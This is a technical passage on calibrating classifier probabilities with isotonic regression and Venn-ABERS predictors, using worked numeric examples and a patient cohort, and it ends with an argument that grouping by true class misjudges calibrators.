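The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the solution. It sorts the cases by score and starts by giving each case its own outcome as a provisional value. Wherever the value drops from one case to the next, it merges the two neighbours and gives both their average. It repeats this, treating merged cases as one group and weighting each group by its size, until no drop remains. Take five cases:

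| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The outcomes drop once, from 1 to 0 between the scores 0.4 and 0.5. Pooling those two cases gives both a fitted value of 0.5, and the sequence then never falls. Pooling can also create a new drop, which requires more pooling. If the case with score 0.2 had been positive, its value of 1 would have exceeded the fitted value of 0.5, so the algorithm would have pooled all three cases at 2/3.

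The fitted function is a staircase, and the data determine the width of each step. In the example, it lowers the mean squared error from 0.15 for the original scores to 0.10, and the mean log loss from 0.459 to 0.277. The fit can never raise the squared error on the calibration set, because it minimizes that error over all non-decreasing functions, including the one that leaves every probability unchanged.

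The fit gives values only at the calibration scores, so the developer needs a rule for the scores in between. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2014) uses the value at the nearest calibration score, which gives 1 for a new case with score 0.65. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) draws a straight line between neighbouring values, which gives 0.875.

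### Why log loss leads to the same function

Temperature scaling gives different temperatures when the developer minimises different losses. Isotonic regression gives the same function for squared error and for log loss. To see why, consider a group of $n$ cases, $m$ of them positive, that all receive the same probability $p$. The derivatives of the two total losses with respect to $p$ are

$$2\,(np - m) \quad\text{for squared error}, \qquad \frac{np - m}{p(1-p)} \quad\text{for log loss}.$$

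Both are negative when $p$ is below the group's observed frequency $m/n$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so both losses fall until $p$ reaches $m/n$ and then rise.

Two neighbouring groups may have frequencies in the wrong order, say 0.6 for the lower scores and 0.3 for the higher ones. Each group would get its own frequency if there were no constraint. The constraint forces the value for the lower scores down and the value for the higher scores up until they are equal, and the best common value is the frequency of the merged group. This argument uses only the sign of the loss's derivative, so it holds for any loss that falls until the fitted value reaches the group's frequency and rises beyond it.

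Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, prove the result for a broad family of proper scores, including the loss from yes-or-no decisions at any fixed threshold. So on the calibration set, no other non-decreasing function of the score leads to decisions with a lower loss, however a needless treatment is weighted against a missed case.

### Errors that cancel on every step

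Each step of the staircase has the average outcome of its own cases as its value. The differences between outcome and fitted probability therefore add up to zero on every step. In the five-case example, they are +0.5 and −0.5 on the middle step and zero elsewhere. Van der Laan and van der Laan put this in a general form. For every function $h$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} h\bigl(\hat f(s_i)\bigr)\,\bigl(y_i - \hat f(s_i)\bigr) = 0 .$$

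Choosing an $h$ that is 1 on one step and 0 on the others gives the statement for that step alone.

Temperature scaling satisfies only one such equation for the whole calibration set, so in the cohort a surplus of 32 correct answers among the negative predictions cancelled a shortfall of 32 among the positive ones. Isotonic regression prevents this cancellation, so with two classes its predicted-class reliability is perfect on the calibration set.

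The cohort has only two scores. The disease frequency is $40/800 = 0.05$ at the lower score and $150/200 = 0.75$ at the higher one. These frequencies are in rising order, so the algorithm merges nothing and returns 0.05 and 0.75 as the probabilities of disease.

| | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of negative predictions (95% correct) | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.950 |
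| Confidence of positive predictions (75% correct) | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.750 |
| ECE | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted-class ECE | 0.082 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.307 | 0.303 | 0.271 |
| Brier score (halved) | 0.0828 | 0.0819 | 0.0755 |

The log loss and the Brier score reach the lowest values that any function of this model's output can achieve. The treatment decisions also improve, because a probability of 0.75 is below both earlier thresholds, 0.8 and 0.9. The 200 patients with a positive prediction therefore go untreated, which is the less harmful choice under either rule.

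The cohort is an easy case for isotonic regression because its counts represent exact frequencies and each score has at least 200 patients. In a real calibration set of 100 patients from the same population, about 20 would have a positive prediction. The share of those 20 who are ill would have a standard error of about 0.10, not much smaller than the gap of 0.131 that the fit is supposed to correct.

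### Predictions that change class

Temperature scaling keeps a probability of 0.5 at 0.5, so no case changes its predicted class. An isotonic fit can map any score to 0.5, so it can change predicted classes. It changes none in this cohort, where 0.119 becomes 0.05 and 0.881 becomes 0.75. But if only 90 of the 200 patients with a positive prediction were ill, the fit would give them a probability of 0.45, and the model would now predict "healthy" for everyone.

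| Altered cohort, 130 ill and 870 healthy | Before isotonic regression | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 200 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% |
| Ill patients classified correctly | 69% | 0% |
| Healthy patients classified correctly | 87% | 100% |

Overall accuracy rises, but accuracy for ill patients falls sharply. The new probabilities are still correct, since 45% of those 200 patients are ill. The fall comes from the threshold of 0.5, which treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed case were four times as bad, the threshold would be 0.2, and all 200 would still be treated. A developer who recalibrates with isotonic regression therefore also has to revisit the decision threshold, because one tuned to the old scores no longer means the same thing.

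The change in accuracy can be small. In Resin's image study, fitting isotonic regression separately for each class lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.5% to 77.0%.

### Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1

The lowest step has the value 0 whenever the calibration case with the lowest score is negative, and the highest step has the value 1 whenever the case with the highest score is positive. A decent classifier usually meets both conditions. In the five-case example, the fit gives probability 1 to every score from 0.7 upwards, based on two cases. If one later case with such a score is negative, the log loss is infinite.

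Vovk and Petej tested isotonic regression with six kinds of classifier on nine small datasets. The log loss was infinite in all 54 combinations, because at least one test case had an outcome that was given probability 0. They had fitted the step function on the same cases as the classifier, which makes probabilities of 0 and 1 more likely than fitting it on a separate calibration set would. Under squared error, which is at most 1 per case, isotonic regression often came close to the other methods.

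Developers can limit the probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, but Vovk and Petej call such fixes somewhat arbitrary. The insurance pricing paper *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) describes the same weakness at the ends of the range, where a fitted value may be a single customer's claim rather than an average. It recommends isotonic regression for inspecting calibration, but warns that the corrected values are often too crude for setting premiums.

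### Overfitting when cases are few

An isotonic fit with many narrow steps follows the noise in the calibration set. In *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) derive the exact maximum number of steps. A step with $b$ cases can only have a value of the form $a/b$, and every step needs a different value. The values 0 and 1 take at least one case each, 1/2 takes two, 1/3 and 2/3 take three each, and 1/4 and 3/4 take four each. These seven steps use 18 cases, and no set of 18 cases can produce more steps. For large $n$ the maximum is about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$, and for 1,000 cases it is 89. Real data should produce far fewer steps, and Rossellini and colleagues expect from simulations that the number grows like $n^{1/3}$.

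They used this ceiling to bound the calibration error on new cases, which can be above zero even though the error on the calibration set is always zero. If the new cases come from the same population, the ECE shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}$ for any population. Earlier work had proved a faster rate, $n^{-1/3}$, but only under an assumption about how the true frequency varies with the score. Temperature scaling cannot have such a guarantee, because it maps different scores to different probabilities, and an earlier theorem rules out distribution-free guarantees for calibrators that do this.

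The new bound implies that the error goes to zero as the calibration set grows, but it has little practical value for a hospital with 500 labelled patients. With the constants in the proof and the largest possible number of steps, the bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until the calibration set has more than a billion cases.

For small sets, van der Laan and van der Laan recommend considering a rule with two parameters, a scale and an offset, because it can be more stable. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares isotonic regression with an S-shaped curve of this kind for matching automatic scores to human ratings. With 50 cases, the average error was 0.461 for isotonic regression and 0.457 for the curve, with standard deviations across random samples of 0.023 and 0.014. Isotonic regression had slightly lower error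 at 100 and 200 cases and slightly higher error at 295. The differences in average error are tiny and the data are ratings, not classes, so the greater variation between samples is the more useful finding.

Even with unlimited data, isotonic regression can't correct a wrong ranking. If patients with scores around 0.6 are ill less often than those with scores around 0.5, it gives both groups the same average probability, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

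### Ties and discrimination

Isotonic regression assigns the same probability to every case on a step. In the five-case example, the patients with scores 0.7 and 0.9 both get a probability of 1, so a clinic with one free bed can't tell from the recalibrated probabilities which patient the model rated at higher risk.

A common measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one. *proxymate* (2026) proves that a strictly rising function leaves the AUC unchanged, whereas a function with flat stretches can change it. In the example, five of the six positive–negative pairs in the calibration set are in the right order before the fit. The fit turns the sixth into a tie, which counts as half and raises the AUC from 0.83 to 0.92. The AUC rises because the algorithm merges exactly those cases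 whose outcomes contradict the ranking. On new cases the model's original order may be right, and then the tie lowers the AUC.

Brümmer and du Preez answer that adding an arbitrarily small rising slope to the staircase would restore the order and barely worsen the score. In their own speaker recognition work, though, they chose smooth calibrators with a fixed formula and used isotonic regression only for evaluation. A staircase fitted to the test data gives the best score that any non-decreasing correction could achieve on those data, so the gap between a system's score and this best score measures its remaining calibration error. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) uses the staircase in this way and warns that one fitted to other data would no longer be optimal on the test data.

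The decomposition of the Brier score that Resin reports also uses isotonic fits, and the five cases show why. If each distinct score formed its own group, every group would hold one case, and the entire Brier score of 0.15 would count as miscalibration. With the isotonic steps as groups, miscalibration is 0.05. Discrimination also falls, from 0.24 to 0.14, but the higher figure arises only because the mean outcome of a one-case group always equals that case's outcome. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that isotonic grouping can never raise either component.

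### Smoothed variants

Several methods keep the steps' values but replace the flat stretches with slopes. Centred isotonic regression shrinks each step to a single point at the average score of the step's cases, then joins the points with straight lines. Oron and Flournoy (2017) designed it in *Centered Isotonic Regression* for trials that measure how the response to a drug rises with the dose.

They also explain why a flat stretch is a biased estimate. If the true frequency rises from one dose to the next but the observed frequency falls, chance has distorted the observed difference. Pooling sets the difference to zero, which removes only some of the distortion because the true difference is above zero. In their simulations, centring substantially reduced estimation error at typical sample sizes when such reversals occurred. Those trials have a few fixed doses, whereas classifier scores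 are nearly all distinct, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

Resin's version places each point at the median score of its step and adds two end points, so that a score of 0 maps to 0 and a score of 1 maps to 1. A related method by Jiang and colleagues (2011) draws each point at random from the range of its step and joins the points with smooth curves.

| Score | Outcome | Isotonic | Centred | Interpolated between medians |
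|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both variants restore the separation between the cases at 0.4 and 0.5, in the model's original order. Only interpolation between medians also separates the two highest scores. In Resin's image study, interpolation kept the discrimination that the plain step function partly lost.

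Smoothing increases the error on the calibration set, where the step function is optimal by construction. In the example, either variant raises the mean squared error from 0.10 to 0.14. The errors on each step also no longer have to cancel. The probabilities interpolated between medians add up to 2.83, although three of the five cases are positive. The guarantee of Rossellini and colleagues no longer applies either, because a slope gives different scores different probabilities.

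Neither variant removes the extreme values, as the first and last rows of the table show. Centred isotonic regression deliberately leaves runs of zeros and ones unchanged. Venn-ABERS predictors deal with the extreme values by running the isotonic fit twice for every new case, once with each possible outcome added to the calibration data.

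## Venn-ABERS predictors: two isotonic fits for each case

A Venn-ABERS predictor adds each new patient to the calibration set before fitting. Because the patient's outcome is unknown, it fits isotonic regression twice, first with the patient labelled negative and then with the patient labelled positive. The values of these fits at the patient's score are $p_0$ and $p_1$, respectively. Both are estimates of the probability that the patient is positive, and $p_0$ is always the lower. In a large calibration set, one extra patient hardly changes the fit, so the two values are nearly equal.

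Vovk and Petej introduced the method as a special case of Venn prediction. A Venn predictor sorts cases into groups and returns the share of positives in the new case's group, once counting the new case as negative and once as positive. In Venn-ABERS, the groups are the steps of the isotonic fit. "ABERS" comes from the initials of Ayer, Brunk, Ewing, Reid and Silverman, who devised the isotonic algorithm.

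The earlier example had five calibration cases, and plain isotonic regression gave a new case with score 0.65 a probability of 1. The two fits of a Venn-ABERS predictor look like this:

| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.65 (new) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the new case labelled 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | **0.33** | 1 | 1 |
| Fit with the new case labelled 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **1** | 1 | 1 |

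The pair is 0.33 and 1. Its width shows how little evidence five cases give about a score of 0.65, which the single value of 1 did not show.

### Four versions of the procedure

In the original version, the developer also retrains the classifier twice for every prediction, including the new case once under each label. This is infeasible for a large neural network, so Vovk and Petej tried a simplified version that trains the classifier once and fits the isotonic function on the same training cases.

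The simplified version predicted about as well in their experiments, but it lacks the method's guarantee. Their counterexample is a classifier that memorises its training cases. It gives score 0 to training cases from a low-risk half of the population, where one in three is positive, and score 1 to those from a high-risk half, where two in three are. Every new case gets score 2, higher than any training case, so $p_0$ is about 2/3 and $p_1$ is 1, although only half of new cases are positive.

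The inductive version avoids this by fitting on a calibration set not used to train the classifier, which makes it a post-hoc calibrator in the usual sense. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, showed that it is also fast. The developer sorts the calibration scores and computes $p_0$ and $p_1$ in advance for every possible position of a new score, so each patient's prediction requires a lookup instead of two new isotonic fits.

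The cross-validated version splits the labelled data into $K$ folds. Each fold serves once as the calibration set for a classifier trained on the others, which gives $K$ pairs of probabilities for every new case. The method uses geometric means to merge these pairs into one probability.

All four versions handle only two classes. With more classes, users typically run one predictor for each class against the rest, as Ye et al. (2026) do in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*.

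### Where the merged value comes from

Most uses require a single number $p$. Vovk and Petej derive one from the log loss. If the patient turns out positive, $p_1$ was the right member of the pair, and stating $p$ instead costs an extra $\ln p_1 - \ln p$. If the patient turns out negative, $p_0$ was right, and the extra loss is $\ln(1-p_0) - \ln(1-p)$. Raising $p$ lowers the extra loss for a positive patient and raises it for a negative one, so the worse of the two is smallest when they are equal:

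$$\frac{p_1}{p} = \frac{1-p_0}{1-p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}.$$

For the new case with score 0.65, this gives $1/(0.67+1) = 0.60$. The same argument with squared error gives a slightly different rule. With $\bar p$ for the midpoint of the pair,

$$p = \bar p + (p_1-p_0)\left(\tfrac12 - \bar p\right),$$

which is 0.56 here. This form makes it easy to see that merging pulls the probability towards one half, and that the pull grows with the distance between $p_0$ and $p_1$. Vovk and colleagues found almost no difference between the two rules in practice.

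The merged value is never exactly 0 or 1, so the log loss is always finite. For the log-loss rule, Vovk and colleagues give the exact limits of the merged value as $1/(k_-+2)$ and $1-1/(k_++2)$, where $k_+$ and $k_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative calibration cases. These limits matter when one class is rare. If the calibration set contains only ten ill patients, no patient can get a disease probability above $11/12 = 0.917$, however high the score.

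They compared the methods on census data, using 4,000 cases to train six kinds of classifier and 1,000 to calibrate them. Isotonic regression had an infinite log loss with all six, while the inductive Venn-ABERS predictor had a finite log loss that was lower than Platt scaling's each time. On the Brier score, its advantage over isotonic regression was consistent but small. For an average of many decision trees, isotonic regression scored 0.415 and the inductive version 0.412, on a scale where always answering 0.5 scores 1. The cross-validated version scored 0.399, probably because it uses all 5,000 cases for both training and calibration. With the full training set of 32,561 cases, isotonic regression and the inductive version had nearly indistinguishable Brier scores.

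### A large group and a small one

Suppose $n$ calibration cases share the new patient's score, $k$ of them are positive, and the isotonic fit leaves them on a step of their own. Then

$$p_0 = \frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad p_1 = \frac{k+1}{n+1}, \qquad p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The merged value is the estimate given by Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary positive case and one imaginary negative case to the data.

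In the cohort, 200 patients have a positive prediction and 150 of them are ill. A calibration set of only 40 patients from the same population would contain about eight positive predictions, of which about six would be correct.

| | 200 cases, 150 positive | 8 cases, 6 positive |
|---|---|---|
| Plain isotonic regression | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| $p_0$ | 0.746 | 0.667 |
| $p_1$ | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| Width of the pair | 0.005 | 0.111 |
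| Merged value | 0.748 | 0.700 |

The Venn-ABERS predictor and isotonic regression give practically the same probability with 200 cases. With eight cases, isotonic regression gives 0.75, while merging the two Venn-ABERS probabilities gives 0.70.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the real frequency. If it is 0.75, then over many calibration sets with eight such cases, the isotonic value averages 0.75 and the merged value 0.70. Merging therefore introduces a bias, but the merged value varies less between sets, and its mean squared distance from 0.75 is 0.0175, against 0.0234 for isotonic regression. With eight cases, merging gives the smaller mean squared distance if the real frequency is between about 0.14 and 0.86, and the larger one outside that range. If the real frequency were 0.95, the merged value would average only 0.86.

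### The theorem

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the guarantee precisely. Write $p_Y$ for the member of the pair that the true label picks out, which is $p_1$ if the patient is positive and $p_0$ if not. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then

$$P(Y = 1 \mid p_Y) = p_Y .$$

These cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one population. Exchangeability fails, for example, if a hospital calibrates on last year's patients and the disease has since become rarer. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), an application to road traffic, states that the guarantee does not strictly hold in its setting.

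One of the two fits always uses the new patient's true label, though nobody knows at the time which one. That fit is an ordinary isotonic regression on $n+1$ correctly labelled cases, so the value of each step equals the share of positives on it. Exchangeability makes the new patient equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases. So when the new patient lands on a step with value 0.7 in that fit, the patient is positive 70% of the time.

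In the group of eight, if the real frequency is 0.75, $p_0$ averages 0.667 and $p_1$ averages 0.778. The selected value is $p_1$ for a positive patient and $p_0$ for a negative one, so its average is $0.75 \times 0.778 + 0.25 \times 0.667 = 0.75$, which equals the real frequency.

Some useless predictors have the same guarantee. With no calibration data, the pair is 0 and 1, and the selected member is the outcome. This is perfectly calibrated, but the patient learns nothing from it. Vovk and Petej give another example, always forecasting the overall frequency, which would give everyone in the cohort the pair 0.190 and 0.191. The theorem is useful only when the pair is narrow and the model separates the classes well.

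Vovk and Petej also prove a converse, that any method that returns a set of probabilities with this kind of calibration and ignores the order of its training cases must contain a Venn predictor. A method that returns a single number therefore cannot have the guarantee.

### What the theorem leaves open

The merged value has no such guarantee, as Vovk and colleagues note in their abstract. In the group of eight, for example, it averages 0.70, while the frequency is 0.75.

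The guarantee also does not hold for the particular calibration set a hospital has, because the theorem's probability is averaged over calibration sets as well as patients. Suppose 160 of the 200 calibration patients with a positive prediction were ill by chance. Every later patient with a positive prediction would get the pair 0.796 and 0.801, though only 75% of them would be ill.

The theorem does not cover reliability within a class either. In the calibration set of 40 patients, about 32 have a negative prediction and eight a positive one. With exactly these numbers, the merged probability of disease would average 0.076 for negative predictions, where the real frequency is 0.05, and 0.70 for positive predictions, where it is 0.75. Both averages are too close to 0.5, but the error for positive predictions is about twice as large because that group is smaller. Grouping patients by true class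 is even further from what the theorem covers, because the theorem pools ill and healthy patients who have the same selected value.

The theorem guarantees only the average risk among patients with the same selected value, and their individual risks can be very different.

### The claim that the interval contains the true probability

Many descriptions of the method overstate the theorem. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, a benchmark of 21 classifiers, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) write that the interval from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is "guaranteed to contain the true probability" when the data are independent draws from one population. This is false whether "true probability" means the real frequency among patients with the same score or the probability for a particular patient.

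Suppose the real frequency of positives at a given score is 0.75. If eight calibration cases have that score, the interval contains 0.75 only when exactly six of them are positive, which happens in 31% of calibration sets. With 200 cases, exactly 150 must be positive, which happens in 6.5%. More data make the interval less likely to contain the real frequency, because its width shrinks as $1/n$ while the sampling error of an observed frequency shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

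An interval that does contain the frequency has to be much wider. For a group fixed in advance, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{k}{n} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

contains it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. At 90%, this runs from 0.66 to 0.84 for the group of 200, and from 0.32 to 1 for the group of eight. The formula is conservative, but no refinement would bring it near the Venn-ABERS widths of 0.005 and 0.111.

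It is harder still to guarantee that an interval contains one patient's own probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a method's intervals do so at least 90% of the time in every possible population, then, when no two patients have identical inputs, they must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. An interval from 0.746 to 0.751 contains neither. If every patient's probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75, such intervals must also have an average width of at least 0.34, however much calibration data there is. Venn-ABERS intervals shrink towards zero width as calibration data grows, so they cannot provide this guarantee.

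Vovk, who co-invented the method, claims less for it. In *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, Petej and Vovk (2026) aim only for a calibrated value, and they cite the same result to explain why they don't try to cover the patient's own expected outcome. They consider the interval approximately calibrated if it is narrow enough. The popular statement should be that one end of the interval is always a perfectly calibrated prediction, but we can't tell which end until we know the outcome.

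### What the width tells a user about a small class

The gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ measures how far one extra patient can move the fit. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) treats a large gap as a sign of low confidence in the probability estimate, and Vovk and Petej advise users to keep both values for this reason. They merge the two into one probability only to compare methods with standard scores.

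When the new patient joins the same group in both fits, the width is $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases in that group, so a user can calculate $n$ from the width. A width of 0.111 means eight cases, and a frequency of 0.75 observed in eight cases has a standard error of about 0.15. With 40 calibration patients, a positive prediction has a width of 0.111 and a negative one about 0.03. From these widths, the user can see that the positive predictions are based on far fewer cases, which a single probability would not show.

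The pair does not provide a margin of safety, though. Under the earlier rule, a doctor treats only when the probability of disease exceeds 0.8, so a pair of 0.667 and 0.778 would mean no treatment. But if the real frequency for these patients were 0.85, about a third of calibration sets with eight such cases would still contain six positives or fewer, and both values would then fall below 0.8.

The width also depends on how many calibration cases have similar scores, regardless of class. In the cohort, the 40 ill patients with a negative prediction share their score with 760 healthy ones, so with the full calibration set their pair is 0.050 and 0.051. The ill patients whom the model misses therefore get the narrowest intervals. A wide interval can show a user that few calibration cases have similar scores, but a narrow one is not evidence that the model performs well on a rare disease.

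### Generalised Venn calibration and guarantees for chosen groups

The proof of the theorem uses only one property of isotonic regression, that errors cancel on every step. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, use this to allow any calibrator that groups cases and makes the errors cancel within each group, and any smooth loss in place of squared error. They refit the calibrator with each possible outcome of the new case and collect the predictions. The resulting set always contains one prediction that is perfectly calibrated on average over calibration sets.

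This guarantee holds for any choice of groups, but the choice determines whether the set is useful. If each case has its own group, the set contains every possible outcome, and if all cases share one group, the set is narrow but every patient gets the same prediction. Isotonic regression chooses its groups from the data, and van der Laan and Alaa prove that, under some regularity conditions, the squared calibration error of each prediction in the set shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$. This result holds for the calibration set at hand, so it partly addresses one limitation of the original theorem, though only when the calibration set is large.

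Two other extensions concern numerical outcomes such as costs. A cost can be arbitrarily large, so trying every possible value for the new case would make the interval infinitely wide. Petej and Vovk solve this by replacing the most extreme outcomes with less extreme ones from the calibration set. The single predictions they derive from their intervals improved somewhat on standard methods for larger training sets, but not for small ones. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* constructs intervals that contain a calibrated prediction with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%.

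Applied to a two-class problem, van der Laan and Alaa's other main proposal, Venn multicalibration, bears directly on reliability within classes. The user lists groups of patients in advance, and the groups may overlap. The method adds a correction for each group to the model's probabilities, fitting the corrections once for each possible outcome of the new patient. The resulting set contains a prediction $p^*$ that is right on average in every listed group $B$:

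$$E\bigl[\,Y \mid X \in B\,\bigr] = E\bigl[\,p^* \mid X \in B\,\bigr].$$

In the cohort, the user could list two groups, patients with a negative prediction and patients with a positive one. For a new patient with a positive prediction, the method would then return 0.746 and 0.751, the same pair as Venn-ABERS, because each group has only one score. When a group has many scores, the guarantee covers only the group's average, so it is weaker than predicted-class reliability, which has to hold at every level of confidence.

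Listing many groups makes the set wide when data are scarce. Van der Laan and Alaa tested the method on six datasets with numerical outcomes rescaled to between 0 and 1, and corrected for every input variable. The average width of the set was 0.009 with 4,354 calibration cases and 18 variables, but 0.665, most of the possible range, with 797 cases and 101 variables.

On this second dataset, an ordinary correction without the Venn step more than doubled the calibration error across the variables, from 0.0099 to 0.0209. The calibrated member of the Venn set had an error of 0.0055, but a user could not have identified that member without knowing the outcome. The width of the set would at least have given the user reason to distrust the ordinary correction.

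The groups must depend only on what is known about a patient at the time of prediction. A user can therefore ask for guarantees by predicted class, age or hospital, but not by true class.

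## Grouping cases by their true class

Some researchers nevertheless judge calibrators by true class, and conclude that recalibration harms individual classes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A calibrator minimises a loss averaged over the whole population, so the fit does not protect any single class.
2. After recalibration, confidence and accuracy disagree more than before among the cases that truly belong to each class.
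3. Recalibration has therefore damaged reliability within classes.

Bench and colleagues reason this way about detecting atrial fibrillation, the irregular heartbeat in their study. They say the poor per-class results are expected because the methods' "optimisation targets prioritise global calibration", and suggest that a clinic may prefer a method with worse overall reliability if it is more reliable for each class. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into advice for device manufacturers and clinicians. It recommends the method with the best trade-off between predictive performance and reliability in subsets of the data, and suggests class as one way to form the subsets. If the argument is wrong, a manufacturer who follows this advice could reject a good calibrator.

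Both premises can be true, since all three calibrators are fitted to the calibration set as a whole and anyone can check the disagreement by counting. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because reliable probabilities need not agree with accuracy inside each true class. The constant forecast of 0.19 was fully calibrated and did not agree with it, and the same is true of most calibrated models.

### Exact calibration, sorted by true class

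Suppose a two-class model gives each case a probability $s$ of being positive, and these probabilities are exactly calibrated, so a share $s$ of the cases with that value is positive. Let $h(s)$ be the density of cases at $s$. A case has confidence $c$ (above 0.5) if either $s=c$ and the model predicts positive, or $s=1-c$ and it predicts negative.

The positive cases with confidence $c$ therefore come from two places. Those at $s=c$ number $c\,h(c)$, and the model classifies them correctly. Those at $s=1-c$ number $(1-c)\,h(1-c)$, and the model gets them wrong. The accuracy among true positives at confidence $c$ is

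$$\frac{c\,h(c)}{c\,h(c) + (1-c)\,h(1-c)}.$$

Setting this equal to $c$ and simplifying gives $h(c) = h(1-c)$, so accuracy matches confidence only if the model gives the probability $c$ exactly as often as $1-c$. For true negatives, $h(c)$ and $h(1-c)$ swap places in the formula. This is an original derivation, not a published result, and uses only the definition of calibration.

In a screening programme, negative predictions usually far outnumber positive ones. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 people a 0.9 probability of disease and 9,000 a 0.1 probability. All 10,000 predictions have confidence 0.9, and 90% are right.

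| Confidence 0.9 | Predicted correctly | Predicted wrongly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| Truly healthy | 8,100 | 100 | 98.8% |
| All | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

The model looks badly overconfident about ill people and too cautious about healthy ones, although every probability it gave is exactly right. If it had given 0.9 to 5,000 people and 0.1 to another 5,000, accuracy would have been 90% in both true classes.

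The same result holds for any number of classes. If predicted-class reliability is perfect, a fraction $c$ of the cases that the model assigns to class $k$ with confidence $c$ are correct. Accuracy among the cases that truly belong to class $k$ has the same numerator, the correct predictions of $k$, but its denominator includes the missed cases of $k$ instead of the false alarms for $k$. At each confidence level, the two fractions are therefore equal only if the model makes as many false alarms for $k$ as it misses cases of it. A class that the model rarely predicts tends to have more misses than false alarms, so the model looks overconfident on that class.

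Even when classes are the same size, a calibrated model's confidence can differ from its accuracy within each true class. For example, a calibrated model gives 300 people a 0.9 probability of disease and 600 people a probability of 0.3, and half of the 900 people are ill. It predicts disease for the first group with confidence 0.9 and no disease for the second with confidence 0.7, so among the ill people, every prediction with confidence 0.9 is correct and every prediction with confidence 0.7 is wrong. Balancing a test set may therefore not solve the problem, and it also changes the frequencies that the probabilities are supposed to match.

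### The cohort sorted by true class

The table compares the two ways of grouping for the cohort of 1,000 patients, 190 of whom are ill. Each gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, with a separate bin for each distinct confidence value.

| Gap between confidence and accuracy | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly healthy (810 patients) | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.093 |
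| Truly ill (190 patients) | 0.091 | 0.121 | 0.397 |
| Predicted negative (800 patients) | 0.069 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Predicted positive (200 patients) | 0.131 | 0.160 | 0 |

Grouping cases by true class makes isotonic regression look worse than temperature scaling, although only temperature scaling did real damage. Isotonic regression's new probabilities of disease, 0.05 and 0.75, are exactly right, but the gap for ill patients is more than four times as large as before calibration. Temperature scaling made the positive predictions less reliable.

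Part of the jump to 0.397 comes from the bins. Before isotonic regression, every patient had the same confidence, so the 150 ill patients whom the model caught and the 40 whom it missed shared a bin, and their errors largely cancelled. Afterwards, the 150 have confidence 0.75 and are all classified correctly, while the 40 have confidence 0.95 and are all misclassified. If an analyst put all ill patients in one bin, mean confidence would be 0.792 and accuracy 0.789, a gap of only 0.003. The gap is this small only because of the particular counts, but two studies of the same predictions could report that isotonic regression made true-class reliability much worse or nearly perfect, depending only on the bins.

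For a single patient, the gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if wrong) is one minus the probability assigned to the true class. For an ill patient given a 0.05 probability of disease, the gap is 0.95. The true-class gap equals the average of these single-patient gaps when no bin mixes right and wrong predictions, as here after isotonic regression. Otherwise, it is at most that average.

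In a calibrated model, the probabilities of disease add up to the number of ill patients. The total probability of disease given to healthy patients therefore equals the total by which ill patients' probabilities fall short of 1. In the cohort, each total is 75.5, which averages 0.093 over the 810 healthy patients and 0.397 over the 190 ill patients. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives this relation for any calibrated two-class model. If a share $\mu$ of the population is positive, the average shortfall in the probability of the true class is $(1-\mu)/\mu$ times as large among positives as among negatives, which here is $0.81/0.19$, or about 4.3. Unless a calibrated model predicts perfectly, the smaller class has the larger average shortfall.

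### The same mistake in forecasting

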